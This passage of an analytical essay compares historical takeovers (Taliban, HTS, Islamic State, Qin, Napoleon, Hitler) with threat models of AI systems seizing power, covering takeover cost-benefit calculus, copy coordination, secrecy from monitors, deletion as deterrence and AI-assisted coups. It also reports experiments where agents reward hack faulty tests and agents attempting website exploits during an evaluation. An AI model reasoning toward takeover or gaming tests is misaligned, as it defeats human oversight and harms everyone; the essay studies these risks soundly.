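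| Cortés, 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors | Fought and lost |
| Pizarro, 1532 | 168 | Inca generals, later on | Held back while he had the emperor |
| JNIM, up to December 2026 | About 6,000 | FLA | Still fighting, with foreign help |

The winning forces varied widely in size. Pizarro won with 168 soldiers, while Mexico's cartels have about 1,000 times as many members and have not taken the presidency, though they may not want it. All the winners got large numbers of people outside their own ranks to obey them, join them or stand aside. Several also gained control of an authority that people already obeyed, such as an army's command or an emperor.

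Among insurgents, larger groups seem to win more often, as they did in RAND's data, and the Taliban and HTS were both much larger than JNIM. But winning also makes a group larger. Cortés landed with 500 men and ended with a larger army, so whether his case is evidence for or against the importance of scale depends on which number we use. An attacker's size at the start is the fairer measure because later victories can't have affected it.

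Coordination is a better explanation, up to a point. HTS and the Taliban could negotiate a deal centrally and have their fighters keep it, which is harder for a loose alliance like JNIM. Yet Cortés had to fight other Spaniards in the middle of his campaign, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war before they had finished conquering Peru. This infighting did not stop either conquest, perhaps because the Spaniards' opponents were even more divided.

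The defender's weakness explains more than either, and the clearest evidence comes from comparing the same attacker at different times. In 2015 the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz, and Afghan forces with American air support retook it within about two weeks. Six years later, without that support, the army lost nearly the whole country in about two weeks. HTS spent years confined to north-west Syria and broke out when Assad's allies could no longer do much to help him. Both groups had improved by then, but probably not nearly enough to explain the difference.

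An attacker can cause some of this weakness. The Taliban isolated the outposts that later surrendered, and JNIM's blockade is meant to have a similar effect on the government in Bamako. But neither group could order a foreign power to leave, and the Taliban had to wait many years for that departure.

These cases therefore favour the scale explanation only slightly. If we judge them 1.5 times as probable under that explanation as under either rival, its probability in the earlier example rises from 47.4 to 57.5 per cent. A clear trend would raise it to 73 per cent. Mali could still change the estimate. If JNIM took and held Bamako with roughly its present numbers, while the Russians and the drones were still there, size and foreign backing would both look less important.

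## Why control of one country has not led to control of the world

The Taliban and HTS each took over a country and stopped at its borders. Neither had set out to rule the world, but states and movements with much larger ambitions have also fallen far short of it. A coup plotter has to win over only one army, whose officers would mostly rather not fight each other, but capturing one government gives a would-be world ruler no authority over the nearly 200 others.

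### Obstacles beyond the border

Suppose that a group had a 50 per cent chance of capturing any country it tried to take, which is about the success rate of coups. If the attempts were independent, its chance of capturing the ten most powerful countries in a row would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent. Real attempts would affect one another, though, because each conquest could make the next one easier by adding soldiers and tax revenue, or harder by alarming the remaining countries.

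Distance also works against a conqueror. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient, and Military Strategy Magazine explains it with two countries at either end of a line. In an invented example, country A has 100 units of military strength at home and country B has 60. They are 10,000 km apart, and each loses 5 units for every 1,000 km its forces travel. At a distance of x thousand km from A, the two are equally strong when

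100 − 5x = 60 − 5(10 − x)

which gives x = 9. B is therefore stronger within 1,000 km of its own territory, although A has two-thirds more strength overall. If better transport cut the loss to 3 units, A would reach B with 70 units and could win. *Going the Distance*, a study of the years 1870 to 1936, argues that states send their forces further as the cost falls or as they grow richer, so distance is a weaker barrier than it used to be.

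Occupying the whole world would also take more than 160 million soldiers or police, under the planners' rule of 20 for every 1,000 hostile inhabitants. That is several times as many people as serve in all the world's armed forces. A conqueror could manage with far fewer if the existing police and officials kept working, as they usually do after a coup. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) describes a long-running dispute about whether conquest pays. Some scholars find that a modern conqueror spends more on holding territory than it gets out of it, and others find the opposite.

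The answer affects how long other governments have to start balancing, which means joining forces or arming themselves against an actor that threatens to dominate them. For example, an attacker with 30 units of strength might face six rivals with 12 each.

| Rivals conquered | Remaining rivals, combined | Attacker, if each conquest adds 6 | Attacker, if each conquest costs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
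| 0 | 72 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 | 27 |
| 2 | 48 | 42 | 24 |
| 3 | 36 | 48 | 21 |

Rivals have to unite before the third of them falls if a conqueror gains from its conquests, and before the fifth falls if it doesn't. But uniting is hard because a state may leave the fighting to its neighbours, the same problem that makes it hard for cartels to lobby together. A state may also join the attacker in return for a share of the spoils, which political scientists call bandwagoning.

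### Nuclear deterrence

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a government that is about to lose everything might use them. If one of the nine tried to conquer the other eight, and each of the eight had a 50 per cent chance of firing when facing defeat, the chance that none would fire would be 0.5^8, or about 0.4 per cent. Destroying the weapons in advance would be very difficult, because several of these countries keep some of theirs on submarines.

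Nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. This is limited evidence that nuclear weapons prevent conquest, since such states have existed only since 1945 and nobody has seriously tried to conquer one. The weapons have not prevented smaller attacks on their owners. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. They also do not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed.

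Deterrence is least useful against a takeover from inside. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they did not stop Gorbachev's own colleagues from detaining him that August. Plotters who take over a nuclear state also gain its arsenal, so other countries may find them as hard to remove as the government they replaced.

A terrorist group in hiding has no cities to retaliate against, but it acquires some if it starts to govern.

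### The rise and fall of Islamic State

Islamic State is the main modern example of an armed group that won territory and openly sought far more. In June 2014 its fighters captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and routed the Iraqi army. On 29 June it declared a caliphate, a state that claims authority over all Muslims.

At its peak that autumn, the group held 41,000 square miles of Iraq and Syria and ruled more than eight million people, according to the Wilson Center's *ISIS After the Caliphate* (2018). BBC News' *Islamic State and the crisis in Iraq and Syria in maps* puts the population at about 10 million, and *Rolling back the Islamic State* (Jones, 2017) puts it at nearly 12 million. Even the highest estimate is less than 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

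ICSR's *Caliphate in Decline* (2017) estimates that the Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014, more than 400 times what its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had collected in Anbar in a year. Most of the money came from taxes, oil and confiscated property, so the group needed land to pay for the war, and each defeat left it with less money to prevent the next one. By 2016 its revenue was at most $870 million.

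The United States began bombing in early August 2014, less than six weeks after the declaration. Eventually 32 countries contributed troops to the coalition, according to the Global Coalition against Daesh's *10 Years On…Territorial Defeat* (Daesh is an Arabic name for the group). Local forces, including the Iraqi army, Kurdish fighters and militias backed by Iran, did most of the ground fighting. Many of these forces distrusted one another, and Iran and the United States were old enemies, but they all fought Islamic State.

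| Date | Islamic State's territory |
| --- | --- |
| Autumn 2014 | At its peak |
| After May 2015 | No new cities captured |
| End of 2016 | 43 per cent lost |
| November 2017 | 98 per cent lost |
| 23 March 2019 | Last village lost |

The caliphate lasted four years and nine months, according to the dates in AFP's *Islamic State's 'caliphate' in Syria, Iraq* (2019). Its enemies were slow to defeat it, given that they had air forces and vastly more money. By the end of 2016 the group had lost 57 per cent of its territory in Iraq but only 27 per cent in Syria, according to Pentagon figures cited by USIP, a US institute that studies conflict. In Iraq the coalition could work with a government and its army, whereas in Syria it opposed the government and had to rely on other forces.

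Islamic State no longer governs any part of Iraq or Syria, but it survives as an underground organisation and can still kill people. In December 2025 an insider attack in Syria killed two American soldiers and an interpreter. The United States responded with 70 strikes, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General (2026).

### Whether global aims hastened its defeat

The New Statesman argues that Islamic State would probably still have a state if it had fought only in the region. Neither the Syrian nor the Iraqi army could contain it, and President Barack Obama did not want another war in the Middle East. But the group kept provoking Western countries, especially by beheading hostages.

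The order of events only partly supports this. The United States began bombing while the group was advancing on Erbil, the capital of Iraq's Kurdish region, and had trapped thousands of people from the Yazidi minority on a mountain. The first video of an American hostage being killed appeared about 12 days later. Regional expansion was therefore enough to bring the United States in, although the killings probably helped extend the bombing to Syria and attract more countries to the coalition.

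Attacks outside the region may have resulted from the group's losses more than they caused them. An opinion article in The Japan Times (2016) describes them as part of a fight for survival by a group that could not win a conventional war. Other jihadist governments fell despite having smaller ambitions. Stewart (2015) notes that foreign intervention also destroyed the one that al-Qaeda's North African branch declared in northern Mali in 2012.

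The Taliban and HTS limited their aims to one country, and no coalition intervened to stop their final advances. HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, is now Syria's president. He visited the White House in November 2025, and his government joined the coalition against Islamic State as its 90th member, according to Ruthven (2026).

Declaring a caliphate also helped Islamic State recruit. The Wilson Center counts more than 40,000 foreign fighters from 120 countries, compared with about 25,000 recruits from Iraq and Syria. A group that promised only to govern eastern Syria would hardly have attracted so many foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) argues that Islamic State wanted global influence partly to support the state it was building, but also that the declaration and the advances before it drew the intervention. By helping to unite Islamic State's enemies, the declaration probably hastened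 the group's defeat, though a group that held Mosul and threatened Baghdad would have faced some foreign response whatever it called itself.

Other jihadist groups have had similar trouble. *Bound to Fail* finds that none of the five jihadist actors it examines overcame the "aggregation problem", the difficulty of turning local successes into regional or global ones. *On the Horizon*, a 2024 survey of the movement, reports that many local branches of al-Qaeda and Islamic State were expanding even as the central leaderships seemed severely weakened.

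### How close Napoleon and Hitler came

Unlike Islamic State, which started from almost nothing, Napoleon started with one of the largest populations in Europe and a state that the French Revolution had rebuilt for war. According to Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the changes included universal conscription, national taxation, direct rule from Paris and promotion by merit. By 1810 Napoleon, his relatives and his allies controlled most of the continent west of Russia. Hui thinks Napoleon was on the verge of dominating Europe.

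Balancing had not stopped Napoleon before 1812. He had beaten one coalition after another, and Austria and Prussia both supplied troops for his invasion of Russia that year. About half of his 600,000 men came from his allies. This made him dependent on governments that were likely to desert him if he lost, and Britain was rich enough to pay them to do so. Most of the army never came back from Russia. Prussia and Austria then changed sides, and the coalition against him took Paris in 1814.

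The political scientist John Vasquez concludes from this that Napoleon lost because he overexpanded, not because other states balanced against him. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and friends, so expansion was unavoidable and the question is how to plan it. Overexpansion and balancing both seem to have mattered. The disaster in Russia gave Napoleon's reluctant allies a chance to turn against him, and without a coalition to exploit it he might have rebuilt his army.

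Nazi Germany came close to dominating Europe, with help from its future enemies. Denmark and Norway did not arm or ally against it in time. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and supplied Germany with oil and grain until the day he invaded. By late 1942 Germany and its allies held most of the continent, from the French coast to the Volga.

Hitler attacked the Soviet Union without first defeating Britain, and in December 1941 he also declared war on the United States. Together his enemies had many more people and factories than he did. German rule was also so murderous that people who might have accepted a change of government, including many Ukrainians who had suffered under Stalin, turned to resistance. Most German soldiers killed in the war died fighting the Soviet Union. Germany surrendered in May 1945, less than six years after invading Poland.

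If the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1941, as many foreign observers expected, Germany would probably have dominated continental Europe for years, but it would still have been far from controlling the world. Neither Hitler nor Napoleon got an army across the English Channel, and by 1945 the United States had an atomic bomb.

### When balancing fails

Many political scientists treat such defeats as examples of a general law that states combine to stop any power that threatens to dominate them. Most of their evidence comes from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight older or non-European systems of states and found no general tendency towards balance. Kaufman and colleagues present the same cases at length, from Assyria in the ninth century BC to East Asia before 1900, and report that one dominant power repeatedly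 emerged.

These cases show that balancing can fail, but not how often. They are not a random sample, and ancient systems that ended in a great empire may have left better records than those that did not.

China is the clearest example. In the mid-fourth century BC, Qin was one of several large Chinese states and had recently lost land to a stronger neighbour, Wei. From 356 BC it introduced conscription, gave land to the men it registered, taxed them heavily and governed them down to the level of single households. Hui counts 95 wars involving great powers between then and 221 BC. Qin started 51 of them and won 47 of those. Its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did too little damage to stop its rise.

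Qin's six main rivals could have stopped it for most of this time, but they spent much of it attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin also didn't seem to be the greatest danger until late. Another state, Qi, was at least as strong until 288 BC, and Qin encouraged the alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BC. After that, Qin was clearly the main threat, but most of the other states were already badly weakened. By 257 BC, Qin held about half of the territory and was stronger than all six rivals combined.

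Qin broke up alliances against it partly through deception and bribery. In 312 BC it promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he abandoned his alliance with Qi. The king agreed, but Qin gave him only six. When an allied army under a general from Wei defeated Qin in 247 BC, Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

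Qin overcame the other barriers too. It dealt with distance by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. It turned the conquered states into provinces, and occupying them took relatively few resources because they already had working bureaucracies. *Serving All under Heaven* adds that many of the period's leading thinkers denied the legitimacy of separate states and wanted a single ruler. Few populations today would be so well prepared for annexation.

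Qin's success was not inevitable. Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, points out that balancing had worked against both Wei and Qi when they were the rising powers. The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, 15 years after it united China, when its heavy taxes and forced labour led to rebellions, but the Han rebuilt the empire on the same administrative foundations.

Leading sea powers are a different, more recent exception. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied five centuries of alliances and found that states often combined against the strongest land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. The more dominant the sea power was, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. They suggest that sea powers mostly want access to markets and so threaten other countries' territory less. If that is right, a state can become much stronger than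 its rivals without provoking them, provided it does not seem to want their land. It would still lack decisive power, because the others would keep their armies and could later combine against it.

All this weakens the high-bar explanation, at least the version in which takeover is very hard for anyone, however large or well organised. Qin conquered every major rival in its region, and Hui attributes this largely to superior organisation, which fits the scale explanation better. But Qin already had an army, a tax system and a territory, so its success is little evidence of what a cartel or a terrorist network could do.

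Controlling a region is also far short of controlling the world. Even Rome at its height had an independent rival, the Parthian Empire, on its eastern border. The high-bar explanation is stronger if it relies on nuclear weapons, hostile populations and the number of countries, and treats balancing as helpful but unreliable.

Balancing in Europe drew on help from outside the region, so it may fail against an attacker that already dominates every major region. Kaufman and colleagues discuss the theory that outside powers, especially Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered Europe's conflicts and restored the balance. Napoleon and Hitler both lost to coalitions that drew much of their strength from beyond the area they had conquered.

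### Weak institutions and mobilised societies

In June 2014 the Iraqi army lost Mosul within days to a much smaller force. In July 2017 it retook the city after nine months of fighting, with coalition air support. The first battle was a very poor guide to Iraq's ability to resist, as the second showed.

Most institutions are built for routine threats. A company spends on security what it thinks the risk from ordinary burglars and hackers justifies, and a country at peace spends a small part of its GDP on defence. The United States spent less than 2 per cent of its GDP on defence in 1939 and more than a third in 1944. Its annual production of military aircraft rose from about 2,000 to about 96,000 over the same period. An attacker who studied American defences in 1939 would have found plenty of weaknesses but learned little about how strong the country would be five years later.

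The low-bar claim is therefore more convincing about how an attack starts than about how it ends. Even if institutions are as badly defended as the claim's supporters believe, the societies they belong to may still be able to defend themselves very well once they try.

Mobilising takes time, however, and somebody has to recognise the danger first. The Taliban captured Kabul only nine days after taking their first provincial capital. Qin's expansion took more than a century, but for most of that time its neighbours had other enemies to worry about. When Qin began its final campaigns in 236 BC, the neighbours called up everyone they could, including women and teenagers. Each state fought alone, and within 15 years Qin had conquered them all.

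## Whether the same barriers would hold against AI systems

Every attacker in the record was human and needed sleep, wages and some reason to trust their accomplices. Some of the barriers depend on those needs and may not hold against AI systems. Others would hinder any attacker, and one or two look harder for an AI to overcome than for a cartel.

### Aims, and what else an AI could do

The aims explanation relies on the fact that ruling the world is a poor way for people to get most of what they want. Writers who worry about AI reply that a capable AI might seek power whatever its ultimate goal, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. Stated this briefly, the argument proves too much, since money would help almost everyone, yet few people rob banks.

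The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the conditions under which an AI would have good reason to attempt a takeover. It would have to make plans, carry them out reliably and include takeover among the options it considers. It would also have to care about results in the world over a long enough period. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

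Carlsmith expects developers to build most of these features on purpose, because a system that can run a company needs them. He is less sure about the time horizon, because a system trained to make money over the next year need not have goals that extend to the next century.

An AI with all these features still has to compare takeover with its alternatives. For Carlsmith, the comparison depends on the chance of success, the value of winning, the cost of failing, the best peaceful option and any objections the AI has to the means, such as lying or killing. In a simplified form, the AI should try only if

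p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > B

Here p is the chance of success, S and F are the values of succeeding and failing, I is the weight of the AI's objections, and B is the value of the best peaceful option. The cartel boss made the same calculation, with F and I at zero. If S is 100 and B is 60, an AI that loses nothing by failing and has no objections needs a chance of success above 60 per cent. If it values failure at −100, perhaps because its developer would delete it, it needs a chance above 80 per cent. Objections worth 30 raise the threshold to 95 per cent.

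Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments for AI risk assume that an AI's chance of successfully taking power is close to 100 per cent. The consequences of failure then hardly matter, and a very capable planner may find some route to power that its objections to violence or deception do not rule out. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that only has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. If success is uncertain and there are few routes to power, even roughly instilled objections might be enough to stop an attempt. The difficulty of taking power therefore affects how many AI systems would try as well as how many would succeed.

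The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that an AI would probably do well by peaceful means, since it could obey the law, trade, grow rich and buy what it wants. As takeover gets easier, he adds, its extra benefit may also shrink, because a powerful AI can already get much of what it wants by compromise. If trade is worth 95 to an AI and conquest 100, the AI would do better to trade whenever conquest would set it back by more than 5, even if it were certain to win. He also argues that almost everyone lives among people who do not fully share their values, and that if this were enough to cause violent takeovers, history would contain far more of them.

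The record supports Barnett when the parties are roughly equal in strength, or when the stronger one can buy what it wants, as cartels do when they bribe policemen. It is less reassuring when one side is much stronger. The Spanish broke their treaty with Cortés's native allies once they no longer needed help. Trade benefits the stronger side while the weaker side has something to sell or could do serious damage in a fight, and humans might eventually have little to sell and little ability to fight. Critics also object that a lawful takeover could still be a disaster, for example if AIs lobbied for the right to run factories whose heat made the planet unlivable. Barnett would be much less troubled if AIs acquired most of the world's wealth peacefully, but many people would reject that moral judgement.

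Current AI systems show little sign of wanting to rule. For example, nothing suggests that the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face was trying to control a country. But this is poor evidence about how stronger systems would behave, because a weak AI that expected to lose to a government would have the same reason as a cartel to leave it alone.

### Scale

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, comes from comparing the cost of creating an AI with the cost of running it. He assumed that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, and that its developer could then use the training computers to run copies. If training takes T operations and one copy needs r operations a second, the number of copies that can run for a year is

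T / (r × 31.5 million)

because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With round numbers chosen for illustration, a training run of 10^30 operations and a system that needs 10^14 a second would give about 320 million copies. Karnofsky put his total at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. He considered this only a start, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

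The figure of 320 million copies assumes that all the hardware would be free to run them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to a similar assumption in forecasts of automated AI research, because the developer would still need computing power to serve customers and train its next model. Its very rough guess is that 60 per cent of a laboratory's computing power would go to customers, 30 per cent to training and 10 per cent to experiments. If only the 10 per cent for experiments were available, there would be 32 million copies.

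Later estimates start from hardware that exists or that companies have planned. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI could match on tasks that AI could already do. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A person thinking at a normal speed for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which suggests 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed more than 240,000 tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the methods, Epoch AI reached a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

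*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run at once. High-bandwidth memory limits the production of AI chips, so Li and Bye calculated how many chips manufacturers could make with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the best models. Because agents work through nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had predicted fewer, much better workers at a single company.

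| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Copies of the first human-level AI, on the computers that trained it | Several hundred million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's equivalent in human workers, on tasks AI could already do | 7 million |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superintelligent copies at one company by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person | About 1 million |
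| Li and Bye, 2026 | Agents using the best models, across the whole industry | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | Agents using a cheaper model on the same chips | About 1.9 billion |

The numbers are arriving well before 2036, but AI systems do not quite have the abilities Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. That standard may be high, and the models are improving, but an agent that fails this test is not yet a full substitute for a remote worker.

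No attacker would get all the agents either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A quarter of Li and Bye's range is 8 to 43 million agents, most of them doing customers' work, and delays in building data centres could postpone even those. The total is still at least 47 times the combined membership of Mexico's cartels. The industry's capacity to run agents is also growing quickly, as Li measured in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

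Size is therefore the limit that AI systems are most likely to escape. Large numbers would not be enough by themselves, as Aum Shinrikyo's Russian followers showed. And if only one agent in a million wanted to take over, there would be 171 plotters even at Li and Bye's highest figure, about as many as in a small terrorist group, and they would have no obvious way to find one another.

### Whether copies would act together

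A cartel has to pay its members, watch them and sometimes kill them, because they have interests of their own. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so they might agree from the start. Karnofsky only assumes that AIs coordinate, so his essay is not evidence that they would.

Whether copies of an AI system would cooperate depends largely on what their goals refer to. If every copy wants the world to contain more paperclips, it doesn't matter to them which copy makes the paperclips, so they can divide the work and trust each other to do it. If each copy wants its own task to succeed, two copies working for rival firms have opposing aims despite having the same weights, like identical twins applying for the same job. Companies mostly assign copies to separate tasks for separate customers, so copies with the same weights may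 not share a goal.

Copies of an AI system that agreed to a plot would still have to organise themselves. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress, because their work has to be divided, coordinated and put back together. A plot with millions of AI members would have the same problem, though its members would not steal its funds.

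*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), from Harvard Business School, provides some of the best recent evidence on how agents influence one another. It describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents received programming problems where one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

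Among agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had passed, and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Where the honest agents stayed silent, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent did three rounds later.

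This looks alarming, but it is imitation. Members of a joint plan do different things that pay off only together, so each relies on the others. The agents that cheated each passed their own test, whatever the rest did. They also showed little loyalty to the cheater. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat, it made no difference whether the code was anonymous or came from an accepted teammate. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect either, whereas a warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18. (Warnings did much less once the record had accepted the cheat, when 82 per cent still cheated.)

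The agents also did not form a lasting common purpose. Those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 per cent versus 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

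The results are also evidence against the idea that copies always behave alike, since the same model cheated rarely or almost always depending on what it had just read. Behavior varied even more between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

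A few AI agents with a plan might still get many others to join by imitation, as coup plotters do with undecided commanders. Vaid's experiments do not test this, because copying a trick that completes one's own task is a much smaller step than joining a revolt.

### Secrecy

Large human groups struggle to stay hidden because each additional insider might talk. Copies of an AI have no families to confide in, and their choices may be strongly correlated. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance that all keep quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. If 1,000 AI copies each had the same 1 per cent chance but always made the same choice, the chance that all keep quiet would be 99 per cent. Real copies would presumably fall somewhere in between, given how much Vaid's agents varied with their circumstances.

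In other respects an AI has much less privacy than a terrorist. It runs on other people's computers, and the owners can record what it writes and test the same system thousands of times. They can also replay a decision with different details to see what the system would do, which no police force could do with a cartel boss. Models that report what they see, as Claude did in Vaid's experiments, could also act as informers.

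Operators do catch some misbehaviour. Epoch AI has published an incident report about agents that attempted exploits on its website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. But we cannot tell from the caught cases how many others went unnoticed.

Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. Civil wars and revolutions usually follow some signs of trouble, but the fighting starts quite suddenly, when people see a chance to win together. In his scenario there are scattered incidents, but AI is so useful that the world keeps installing it, while most of the systems behave well and wait. Their organisation would be in plain view and only their aim would be hidden, which would avoid much of the usual conflict between size and secrecy. The scenario also requires a great many copies to have the same hidden aim and to keep it through testing and retraining, and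 Vaid's results offer no support for that.

### Fear of retaliation

States hold back partly because they have cities and trade to lose. An AI has neither, but its developer can delete it, retrain it or turn off its servers. These threats are more believable than threats of nuclear retaliation, because carrying them out kills nobody and usually costs the developer little.

Whether punishments deter an AI depends on what it wants. A system that cares only about its present task loses little if its developer shuts it down afterwards. Deleting one copy may also matter little to a system whose other copies share its goals. A threat works only if good behaviour leads to something better than the punishment. In the earlier example, an AI that valued failure at −100 and its peaceful option at 60 needed an 80 per cent chance of success. If it expected its developer to replace it soon with a newer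 model, and so valued the peaceful option at only 10, a 55 per cent chance would be enough.

A government can threaten a cartel boss with prison and offer him a shorter sentence for cooperating. Developers could similarly make cooperation more attractive to AI systems, but this would help only if they understood what those systems wanted.

Deterrence might eventually protect AIs rather than restrain them. Karnofsky imagines that AIs with a protected base and enough weapons could make humans hesitate to attack, as people hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. Before that point, the AIs would be vulnerable because a few places hold most of the servers. Openly challenging humanity at the start would therefore be very risky for them, as it was for Aum.

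### Balancing and the pace of change

Many companies and governments have advanced AI, so an AI attacker would face defenders who also had it. Defenders seem to have had a head start on the weaknesses in cryptography, for example. Ownership of AI computing power is also fairly spread out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, while the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory owned about a third of the world's total and used their share for many other things.

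Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AI *owners* does not help if the AIs side with one another against people. In that case, he argues, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with humans.

But rival AIs would have their own reasons for distrust. If two systems with different goals overthrew humanity together, each would then face a partner that had just helped to overthrow its previous partners. Cartels, and insurgents such as JNIM, have had similar trouble with their allies. AIs might be better than people at making binding agreements, but nobody has shown that they can do so at this scale. Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing any one system from overpowering everyone than about preventing a group of AIs with different values from doing so together.

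Balancing could also fail if defenders depended on the attacker's own model. If a hundred companies all used one model for security, their defences would not be independent, because a hidden flaw or hostile goal in that model would affect all of them.

Even a willing coalition needs time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the technological progress of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If human thinking doesn't speed up too, people have as little time to make decisions as if events kept their real pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours,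 they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably cause such an acceleration, because the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute this picture in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. A ministry that takes five years to replace its filing system will not give an AI control of its work next month, however capable the AI is. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and want governments to reform institutions now.

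Both sides may be right about slow institutions, which delay both the spread of AI and the response to it. Which delay matters more depends on the attacker's route. An AI that needed factories, permits and human partners would have to move at roughly their speed, which would give other countries time to notice. An AI that attacked through access companies had already given it would avoid those delays.

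### A small human group that uses AI

The discussion so far has concerned AI systems that seek power themselves. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a few people could use AI systems to seize power. The explanation based on adversaries' aims offers little reassurance about this risk, because soldiers and politicians have attempted hundreds of coups since 1950.

Coups usually need cooperation from people outside the plot, and this has been one of the main protections against them. Suppose a coup needs ten key people to comply, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If their choices were independent, the chance that all ten complied would be 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If AI systems loyal to the plotters replaced eight of them, the chance would rise to 0.7^2, or 49 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but the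 example shows how replacing people who might refuse could greatly weaken this protection.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about three developments. AI systems could be loyal to the head of a government or company instead of to the law. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or the civil service then uses. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. To counter these, they propose systems that refuse to help with a coup whoever gives the order, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most powerful models.

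A group of this kind would escape several barriers. It could be small enough to keep a secret, because its AI workforce would do work that otherwise requires many people. If its members already held office, people would be used to obeying them. Taking control of one country would normally leave the group far short of decisive power, but a country with most of the world's advanced AI could be an exception.

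The main limit at present is that armies, police forces and ministries still depend on people, who can refuse orders. Plotters would need years of visible purchases and reorganisation to replace enough of these people that refusals could not stop them, and a legislature or a court could object during that time. The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If it had aims of its own, they might unknowingly carry out a takeover on its behalf.

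### Control that people hand over

Cartels, hackers and terrorists all had to get past people who wanted to keep them out. *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only its author's views, argues that a superintelligent AI would not have to. People would already have put it in charge of power grids, finance and much else because it did the work better.

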